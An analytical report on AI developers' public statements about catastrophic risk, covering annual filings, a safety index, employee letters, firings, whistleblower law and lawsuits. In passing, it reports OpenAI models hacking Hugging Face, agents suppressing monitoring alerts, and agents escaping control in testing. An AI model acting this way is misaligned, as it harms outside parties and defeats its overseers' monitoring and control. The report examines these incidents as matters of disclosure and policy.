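US law requires listed companies to file an annual report, called a 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. One section must set out the most significant risks to the company or its securities. For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 of these reports from over 7,000 companies. For 2024, 43% of companies mentioned AI in the risk section, up from 4% for 2020.

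The researchers got this figure by searching for terms such as "machine learning". When they checked 385 matches by hand, only two were not about AI. But one passing mention was enough for a company to count, and the average in 2024 was only 2.7 sentences per company. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business. Some may have been worried about what competitors or criminals would do with AI, while others may simply have added a standard warning.

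To find out what companies were worried about, the researchers read 444 sentences from 50 of them, including the ten largest listed technology companies in the US. Legal and competitive risks came up most often, typically uncertain regulation, disputes over intellectual property and the high cost of investing in AI. The researchers also found growing attention to cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI systems. Many passages were generic, and many did not explain what the company was doing about the risk.

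Competitive risk means nearly opposite things in the two studies. In a 10-K, it is usually the risk that the company will fall behind its rivals, whereas in Saeri and colleagues' list it is the risk that companies will rush out unsafe systems because they fear falling behind. A company can therefore warn investors about the pressure to keep up without mentioning how that pressure might affect safety. The 43% figure shows that AI has become a normal business worry, but it is not evidence that companies discuss catastrophic risk.

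### Nine AI developers compared

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers developers that are not publicly traded. The newest edition, published in July, rates nine companies. One of its 37 indicators is how often, how specifically and how prominently a company and its leaders talk about catastrophic outcomes. The evidence includes blog posts, testimony, interviews and signed statements, but not technical papers, model cards or formal safety policies.

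The institute also runs a public campaign called "Protect What's Human". The institute's president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, has complained that American AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants", The American Bazaar reported. Elon Musk was an early supporter of the institute, which now rates his company xAI. Another of its indicators is whether companies' leaders have signed its October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. A company can therefore look worse in the index for disagreeing with the institute's politics.

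The extreme-risk indicator has no score of its own. Seven outside experts grade each company on all ten information-sharing indicators together, so the institute's written assessment of each company is the useful part.

| Developer | What the company publishes | What its leaders say |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Among the most consistent on extreme risks | Among the most consistent on extreme risks |
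| OpenAI | Sometimes discusses them | Sometimes discuss them; Altman has become slightly more optimistic |
| Google DeepMind | Rarely mentioned them as of 2025 | DeepMind's leaders often discuss them; Google's do not |
| Meta | Long muted, now with more emphasis | Long muted, now with more emphasis |
| xAI | Nothing | Musk has warned about them for years |
| Z.ai | Nothing | Increasingly discuss them |
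| DeepSeek | Staff had begun to engage a little more | The chief executive rarely speaks in public |
| Alibaba Cloud | Rarely discusses them | Rarely discuss them |
| Mistral | Rarely mentions them | The chief executive dismisses them |

Anthropic's warnings have often been specific. In 2023 Amodei told Congress that AI could make it possible to create biological weapons within two or three years. The institute argues that the company's promises have become weaker as its warnings have become stronger. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. It replaced some binding commitments, including one on when to consider pausing, with recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone.

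OpenAI's official documents can be more specific about risks than its chief executive, Sam Altman. In a 2026 policy paper, the company proposed that governments coordinate "containment playbooks" for rogue AI systems that copy themselves and "cannot be easily recalled". At a summit in India that year, Altman said people would probably need superintelligence to work out new ways of governing. That puts off the question of how to control the technology until after someone has built it.

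At Google, executives differ in how they discuss risk. In 2025 interviews with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Hassabis said it was unclear "how controllable" superintelligence would be, while Pichai talked about how recursive self-improvement could speed up creative work. DeepMind's safety policy covers misalignment, but the indicator excludes such policies, so the institute's assessment may make DeepMind look quieter than it is.

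The assessment of Meta has changed the most. In the previous edition, from winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute wrote that the company and its leaders "rarely address extreme risks". In 2026 it found that Meta was increasingly emphasising them after a change of leadership. The evidence for this is fairly thin. The institute cites Meta's updated safety policy, although the indicator is supposed to exclude safety policies. It also quotes a paper on biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure that Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, co-wrote before joining the company. Since joining, Wang has said that people will not trust Meta with a personal superintelligence unless it acts responsibly, which is at most a generic acknowledgement of risk. Part of the change is that LeCun, Meta's best-known sceptic of such warnings, left in November 2025.

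At xAI, the founder, Elon Musk, is the one who talks about catastrophic risk. In 2026 he told the jury in his lawsuit against Altman that AI "could kill us all". He had a reason to stress the danger in court, but he held this view before the trial.

The Chinese developers say less about catastrophic risk, though not all of them are silent. Peng Zhang, chief executive of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), signed the institute's call for a ban on superintelligence. The leaders of the other eight companies did not, including those who warn about extinction. Alibaba Cloud and its leaders rarely discuss the subject. The assessment of DeepSeek predates the company's own policy on catastrophic risks.

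Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, has openly argued against warnings about extreme risks rather than staying silent. He has called such warnings "distraction tactics" and argues that large companies exaggerate the danger to get regulations that would shut out smaller competitors. In an earlier interview, he said there was little scientific evidence for existential risk, and he disputed the claim that language models can produce biological weapons.

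The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, the day before Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*. Its company assessments therefore do not cover the warnings of that summer and autumn, including Altman's and Amodei's speeches to the Security Council.

### Missing statements and motives

Mistral and Alibaba Cloud both publish little about extreme risks. Mistral's CEO, Arthur Mensch, has explained why he does not take these risks seriously, but Alibaba's leaders have not. Counting how often corporate documents mention the risks would not show this difference, because a count does not include the reasons for an omission.

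The 11 general-purpose developers that did not acknowledge misalignment could have had different reasons. Some may not believe it is a real risk. Some may have discussed it in a model card, or regarded it as a problem for the companies whose models they buy. Others may have followed a lawyer's advice to leave it out. Only some of these reasons would make the omission strategic silence.

Saeri and colleagues point to earlier research that found companies report risks to their own finances and neglect risks whose harms fall on the public. Their own results fit this pattern, since companies talk about fraud and privacy but not about the concentration of power. But there is also a more innocent explanation. Discrimination, fraud and data leaks are old problems, and companies already face laws and complaints about them and have routines for reporting them. A compliance department can add AI to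 an existing section on discrimination much more easily than it can write a new section on misalignment.

A company can mention AI risks without being candid about them. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described at least one measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk it addressed. When a company doesn't say, outsiders cannot tell whether it has a plan for its most serious risks or only for the ones that are easiest to discuss.

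Omissions are hard to notice partly because most companies have no standard list of AI risks to report on. Disclosure rules for drug trials make a missing result easier to notice. Saeri and colleagues propose a similar standard for AI, with a common core of risks for every large company and additional ones for its industry and its role in developing or using AI. If the list included misalignment, a developer that skipped it would be declining to answer a direct question, though its reasons might still be unclear.

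## What employees say when their company does not

A count of corporate documents can show what a company left out, but not whether anyone there had something to say about it. Employees' statements can help show whether they did. When a senior researcher writes that colleagues fear a catastrophe, and the company's publications never mention one, outsiders learn that people at the company hold a belief it has not stated.

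One employee's estimate is not the company's view, however, and a company with thousands of staff will employ people of almost every opinion. The most worried employees also have the strongest reason to speak up, so the average employee is probably less worried than public statements suggest. Employees can also be sincere and wrong. Outsiders would learn more from an unpublished test result than from an employee's fears, but companies guard such results much more closely.

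### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that an agreement barred former OpenAI employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*. William Saunders, a safety researcher who had resigned that February, told a Senate hearing in September that the agreement also forbade people to reveal that they had signed it, the San Francisco Public Press reported. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they had no complaints or because they feared losing their equity.

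Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage. Altman wrote on May 18 that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He also promised to change the exit paperwork.

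The threat could have deterred employees who believed it from speaking out, even if OpenAI never carried it out. But the terms covered criticism of every kind, including complaints about pay or management. They show that OpenAI was willing to use employees' equity to avoid criticism, not that it was hiding a particular danger.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how much risk there is of different harms. They added that companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. The risks they listed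 ranged from deeper inequality to human extinction.

The signers asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not to retaliate. The Hill reported that six of the 13 withheld their names. Every current OpenAI employee who signed did so anonymously, according to Tom's Guide.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Google declined to comment. OpenAI's reported answer did not address the letter's most serious claim, that it was withholding information. The letter is good evidence that insiders thought the public was missing something, but the signers gave no example of what the companies knew and had not said. Their confidentiality agreements would explain this, although the withheld information could also have been less alarming than readers imagined.

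### The staff statement of July 2026

"Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, drew far more support. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the signatory list as *Pacing the Frontier*. The copy has 1,134 entries from the day of publication, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz quotes a rough estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed, based on LinkedIn headcounts and slightly later totals.

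Dozens of OpenAI employees signed under their own names, which none of their colleagues had done in 2024. They took a much smaller risk, because OpenAI's chief scientist had also signed and the company endorsed the statement. Anthropic endorsed it too, so the statement does not reveal a belief that management at either company was keeping quiet about.

The statement is more informative about Google and Meta. Neither company acknowledged the danger of racing to build AI in the corporate documents that Saeri and colleagues examined. But in a comment on the statement, Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was "contributing to AI race dynamics" that make a catastrophe much more likely. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, wrote that the industry could not allow the race to continue. Michael Tontchev, who leads work on Meta's safety-testing platform, expected superhuman AI within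 three to ten years and thought the means of controlling it were not on track to be ready.

These comments do not prove that the two companies had suppressed such views. Smith cited the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as a warning sign, but that incident happened months after Saeri and colleagues did most of their search. Only 70 signatories left a public comment, and they disagreed with one another. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought that good outcomes were most likely but that the risk of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet.

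The statement is milder than many of the comments. The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, but did not mention extinction. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called the language careful and slightly vague, and suggested that unsettled US policy might be the reason. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, objected to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected that the public would take this to mean models that break into other companies' servers, while signatories would mean future systems that hide their tracks, copy themselves and eventually crowd out humanity.

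Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous, and defended it. He argued that a blunter text would have attracted fewer people, and that the wording let employees sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. Group statements are therefore a poor guide to how worried their signatories are, because a text that a thousand people can accept will leave out what only some of them believe. Mowshowitz also noticed that one major developer, Musk's xAI, was conspicuously missing.

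### Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger

Jacob Coxon, 27, one of the signatories, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote on X, accusing both of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stressed that Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate given the competitive pressure, but had not called it fake. Researchers could see the danger but carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

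Coxon also said that AI developers sincerely thought their work might lead to human extinction by the end of the decade, in a passage Goedecke quotes in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*. Many readers refused to believe this and suspected a campaign for regulation, self-promotion or an attempt to raise the value of AI companies. Goedecke replied that many AI researchers do hold this view, and that people have been writing about the danger since the mid-2000s.

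Coxon had less to gain than most people from a higher valuation. He told Axios he left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote. He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one.

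Hubinger said "we" when describing the belief that extinction was possible but "personally" when giving the number, so the 10% is not Anthropic's estimate. It is more specific than Amodei's 25%, which has no time limit. Still, outsiders can do little with one researcher's probability. Hubinger's remark about a plan is more useful to them, because the head of alignment science is in a good position to know whether the company has a plan for aligning superintelligence.

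Anthropic's official response was much more general. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had always been open about AI's enormous benefits and unprecedented risks, that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and that it had been the first lab to publish a framework for reducing catastrophic risks. This is compatible with what Hubinger wrote, but the spokesperson did not tell the public, as Hubinger had, that a plan was missing. A few days later, Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown.

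Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, also wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that more senior employees were generally more concerned. If he is right, junior staff are not exaggerating what their superiors think, but his account is based on his impression of colleagues rather than a survey.

Axios reported that outsiders read Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's initial public offering. The post had obvious drawbacks as marketing, since David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, demanded that the offering be paused until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

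Others rejected the warning itself. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called this way of thinking a "doom loop". The AI researcher Gary Marcus took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone. Both men disputed whether Coxon and Hubinger are right, not whether they are sincere. A company can still be strategically silent about a danger it wrongly believes in.

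### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

About three weeks later, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organization. Wang had signed the July statement, adding that companies' incentives could make the race in AI research much faster than was ideal for safety.

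OpenAI said on October 9 that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not say publicly what the researchers had shared.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI itself had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote that he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes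 OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Both accounts could be partly true, since people can break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety. Outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI was protecting a legitimate secret or punishing inconvenient openness without knowing what the three shared. OpenAI had also invited METR in, and METR had published a detailed report on the breach in late August, so the case is not a simple example of a company hiding from scrutiny.

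In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that the company's culture had encouraged people to speak freely and disagree openly. They feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals was discouraging this openness. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing them, because colleagues who do not know exactly which rule the three broke may avoid saying things that are still allowed.

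### How companies limit what employees say

Confidentiality agreements are the broadest restriction. The signers of the 2024 letter complained that these agreements stopped them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Companies have good reasons to use them, such as keeping competitors from learning how a model was trained and attackers from learning how to get past its safeguards. But an agreement broad enough to protect these secrets will usually cover evidence of danger too.

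Equity can discourage employees from criticizing their company even when no contract forbids it, such as after the company withdraws a non-disparagement clause. An employee who owns shares, or expects to receive some soon, loses money if a public warning lowers the company's value.

Some companies also review what their researchers want to publish. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said he left partly because of constraints on publishing. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* took this to suggest that OpenAI was restricting what he could say about AI risks. That is plausible, but a company may also hold back papers to protect trade secrets.

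Employees also fear losing their jobs or careers. Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its ethical AI team, after she protested a colleague's dismissal. Mitchell later recalled being terrified that she would never get another job in technology. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Neither dispute was about catastrophic risk, but employees worried about catastrophe could conclude from them that objecting may get them fired. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation.

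Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's risks. But people who leave a company soon stop learning what is happening inside it.

### Whistleblower protections

California has the most detailed protections for AI employees who report catastrophic risks. They are part of SB 53, a frontier AI law that the governor signed in September 2025. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

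According to the text published by the legal reference site FindLaw, a developer may not punish these employees for such a report or use a contract to prevent one. To be protected, employees need "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. If they sue and show that the report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway, which partly solves the problem of proof.

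The law also requires the largest developers to let these employees report anonymously within the company. The person who made the report receives monthly updates, and directors normally see the reports every quarter.

But the protection is narrow. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, lists several gaps:

- Only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents may report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. It is unclear how many people that includes.
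- Contractors have no protection, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.
- The danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can also sue for damages.

Employees outside the safety teams can still report violations of the law, including false or misleading statements by the company about catastrophic risk.

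SB 53 protects people who warn of a catastrophic danger before it causes harm, although the San Francisco Public Press says it does not. The newspaper is right that the law is narrower than federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard, whether or not it threatens a mass disaster.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 also protected contractors and board members, but legislators removed both groups in early September 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had raised concerns about bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets. At least some developers therefore wanted fewer insiders to have legal protection, though the public record does not show which ones asked for the change.

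The biggest limitation of SB 53 for the public is that it protects employees only when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. These provisions do not protect employees who tell a journalist, post on X or report to METR, a private nonprofit. The law could help a regulator learn something a company has kept from the public, but the public might never hear about it.

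New York's existing whistleblower law sets a lower bar. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and LawAI notes that significant harm to one person is enough. No equivalent federal law covers private companies. In August 2026, Congress was still considering a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley that would apply a similar standard to AI employees nationwide, along with a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face breach and warned the government, a hypothetical case described by Sayidali and colleagues.

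### Employees who speak while still employed

Hubinger's post is good evidence that AI companies do not silence all their staff. He gave odds of extinction and admitted that Anthropic lacked a plan, under his own name, weeks before a planned stock market listing. Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, backed a slowdown in a personal capacity the same week. In July, Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, had written that the world might urgently want "an indefinite ban on AI development".

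Hubinger had some protection because Amodei had already publicly estimated the odds of disaster. An employee of a company whose leaders dismiss the danger would take a bigger risk by saying the same thing.

Hubinger, Steele and Carroll also gave opinions, and none of them published a test result or an incident that their employer had kept confidential. The signers of the 2024 letter complained about undisclosed information, and OpenAI says it fired its three researchers over the handling of sensitive information. A company can let its employees voice their fears and still forbid them to reveal the findings that caused them. Employees who obey leave no public trace, so outsiders cannot count how often this happens.

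## Legal liability as an explanation

An AI developer that describes a danger in its own models gives future plaintiffs something to quote. Fear of lawsuits could therefore explain why developers say so little about particular scenarios. The explanation rests on three premises:

1. A plaintiff can use a company's own statements against it in court.
2. Those statements help prove that the company knew of a danger, which strengthens a negligence claim and can lead to extra damages.
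3. A company that stays silent is therefore less exposed.

The first premise is true and the second is partly true. The third is doubtful, because US law also holds companies liable for failing to warn, and plaintiffs, officials and journalists sometimes obtain documents a company never meant to publish.

### How a company's words become evidence

American courts usually exclude hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they assert. They make an exception for a party's own words, so a plaintiff can quote a chief executive's essay, testimony or blog post against the company. In federal court, the exception also covers statements that employees make about matters within their job while they still hold it. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic lacked a plan for aligning superintelligence could qualify, but a former employee's statement would not. California's courts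 are stricter and generally require that the person had authority to speak for the company.

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable company in its position would have anticipated that kind of harm, whether or not this company did. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' hacks in July 2026, any developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen another one, even if it had never mentioned the possibility. Silence therefore gives a company little protection against negligence claims over a danger its whole industry knows about.

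Actual knowledge matters more for punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. In California, a plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes "despicable" conduct in "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. When the defendant is a corporation, the fault has to lie with an officer, director or managing agent, so proof of what the chief executive knew helps a plaintiff more than proof of what an engineer knew.

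A California appeals court upheld punitive damages against Ford in 1981. Another car had hit a Pinto from behind, and the Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and badly burning a 13-year-old passenger. The jury heard that Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness of the fuel system and that fixing it would have been cheap. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

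The crash tests were so damaging to Ford because they concerned the Pinto. An executive's old speech about the dangers of driving would have helped the plaintiffs much less. Similarly, a report that one of a developer's models keeps escaping from its test environment is much stronger evidence that the developer could have foreseen a particular accident than a remark that AI could end the world.

### The November 2026 complaint

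Four nonprofits have tried to use AI executives' general warnings in court. On November 12, 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, joined by Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two of SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the attack on Hugging Face and then discusses what the companies' leaders have said.

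The nonprofits want an injunction, a court order to stop doing something. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, explains that it would forbid the companies to develop or deploy anything more capable than their best systems as of the day of the filing. It would also forbid AI systems to carry out or direct research on more capable AI by themselves. California's Unfair Competition Law, on which the suit relies, bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned blog post, lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

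- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
- putting advanced AI into use when it could cause a catastrophe;
- putting into use AI that breaks into other people's computers;
- putting into use AI that its developers could lose control of.

The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights the public shares, such as public health.

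Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under the Unfair Competition Law, so punitive damages are not at stake. The nonprofits use the executives' warnings mainly to argue that the danger is serious and close enough for a judge to step in before a catastrophe happens.

| Source | Statement | What it could help the nonprofits show |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but meanwhile "there will be great companies created" (2015) | OpenAI's chief executive knew of the danger from the year he co-founded the company, and expected businesses to profit anyway |
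| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A 25% chance that things go "really, really badly"; a warning about a large biological attack | The risk is large, and there is a known way for it to happen |
| Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement for its share offering | A catastrophic incident could be too big for the entire insurance industry to cover | Money could not compensate the victims afterwards |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | Developing AI is like "summoning the demon"; it could cause "civilization destruction" | Musk has known of the danger since 2014 |
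| A Google DeepMind paper | Human-level AI is plausible by 2030 and could "permanently destroy humanity" | The harm could be extreme and could come soon |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | People must keep control of superintelligence "so it serves rather than endangers us" | Meta accepts that loss of control is a danger |

Anthropic's statement about insurance may be the most useful of these. Judges are more willing to grant an injunction when a later payment could not repair the harm, and Anthropic said something close to that in its amended S-1. It filed the document on November 10, and the nonprofits were quoting it two days later.

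Altman's remark is weaker evidence than it looks. The nonprofits took it from an article by a Stanford research institute, and their version lacks a qualifier. *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Scientific American article by a man who had sued OpenAI in federal court in Hawaii, quotes Altman as saying that AI will "probably, most likely, sort of" lead to the end. The nonprofits' version leaves out "sort of". The Hawaii plaintiff also used OpenAI's own calls for safety measures against it, asking the court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until the company could demonstrate those measures. A developer that recommends a precaution therefore risks having a plaintiff ask why the developer did not take it.

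From these warnings, the nonprofits move to a more specific allegation, that the companies "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". According to Hetzscholdt, they support this by citing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's own acknowledgements that they understand little of how their models work internally. Hetzscholdt finds the concern legitimate but objects that failing to fully understand something is not the same as being unable to control it. Nobody can predict with complete certainty how aircraft or medicines will behave, yet regulators allow them because people can test, monitor and limit the risks.

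The companies that said least were still sued. Zuckerberg's statement is the mildest in the table, yet Meta is a defendant. A company's silence also offers limited protection if its founder speaks publicly about the risks. Musk's AI company had published nothing about extreme risks when the Future of Life Institute assessed it, but the nonprofits could quote Musk, whose first remark came almost nine years before he founded the company.

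The nonprofits may still lose. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers doubt anyone can sue over an existential threat before disaster strikes. Private plaintiffs suing under the Unfair Competition Law must also have lost money or property. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in principle in a medical association's case against a health insurer.

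An earlier environmental case gives the nonprofits modest encouragement. The Sierra Club and other groups accused Exxon Mobil of creating a public nuisance by promoting plastics as disposable when they are not, and of violating the same competition law. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part, Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2025) threw out part of the case and let the rest continue. But those groups complained about existing pollution, while most of the harm the AI plaintiffs fear has not happened.

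Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny reported that, as of November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. The complaint shows that plaintiffs will quote executives' warnings, but it is not yet known whether those warnings will hurt the companies in court.

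### California's case against OpenAI

Four days after the nonprofits sued, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a case that depends much more on specific facts than theirs. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns OpenAI's testing practices and the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta uses OpenAI's public statements in two ways.

The first use is to prove foreseeability. Bonta writes that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that he also cited two recent OpenAI publications, an October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring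 alerts and a November research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta also quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

The second use is to prove deception. OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, and Bonta calls those assurances misleading. This is the more direct legal threat, because a false assurance can itself break the law, while a warning only helps to show what a company knew. The legal risk is greater when a company gives both, because its detailed description of a danger makes it easy to check its claim to have that danger under control.

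Bonta's most striking allegation, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), is that OpenAI told his investigators it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both totals count the same kind of event, OpenAI kept quiet about more than 50 of them. That would be a much clearer case of silence about its own models than anything in Altman's Senate testimony. The motive would still be uncertain, because OpenAI may have considered the remaining incidents trivial or may not have finished investigating them.

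OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack. OpenAI is using its openness as a defence, which a silent company could not do. But the attack looks more foreseeable if every major lab had already identified the problem.

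The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, any profits from the practices, and court orders to change those practices. Even thousands of violations would cost OpenAI only millions of dollars in penalties, so the orders and the lost profits are the greater danger.

### Liability for staying silent

A product's maker has a legal duty to warn users about dangers it knows or should know of. If a warning would have prevented an injury, the victim can sue the maker for not giving one. Courts are still working out how far this duty applies to AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused, at an early stage of the case, to dismiss a family's product liability claims against Character.AI.

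State attorneys general already assume that AI companies have a duty to warn. In a letter to the companies about chatbots that encourage delusions, they listed a duty "to warn users of applicable risks" among the requirements of their states' laws, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025).

Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general, filed the nonprofits' complaint, which uses executives' warnings against OpenAI. His firm has also sued the company for saying too little, on behalf of a woman who says ChatGPT drove her into delusions. According to New Jersey Globe, that suit accuses OpenAI of knowing the risks and suppressing evidence of them "rather than warn users".

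Florida made a similar accusation in June 2026, when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman over harm to ChatGPT's users. Fortune (2026) reported that Uthmeier said OpenAI and Altman had ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company. Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists ten claims, including two for negligence, two under product liability law and one for fraudulent misrepresentation. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful" conduct. A law professor in University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026) pointed out that the complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page about parental controls.

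These cases are about suicide, violence and delusions among users, and the duty to warn fits catastrophes less well. A warning label can lead parents to supervise a child who uses a chatbot, but it can do very little for someone who catches an engineered disease, never used the model that helped to create it and could not have avoided infection by reading a warning. A developer that publishes a frightening scenario therefore gets less legal protection from it than a drug company gets from listing a side effect, while still admitting that it knew of the danger.

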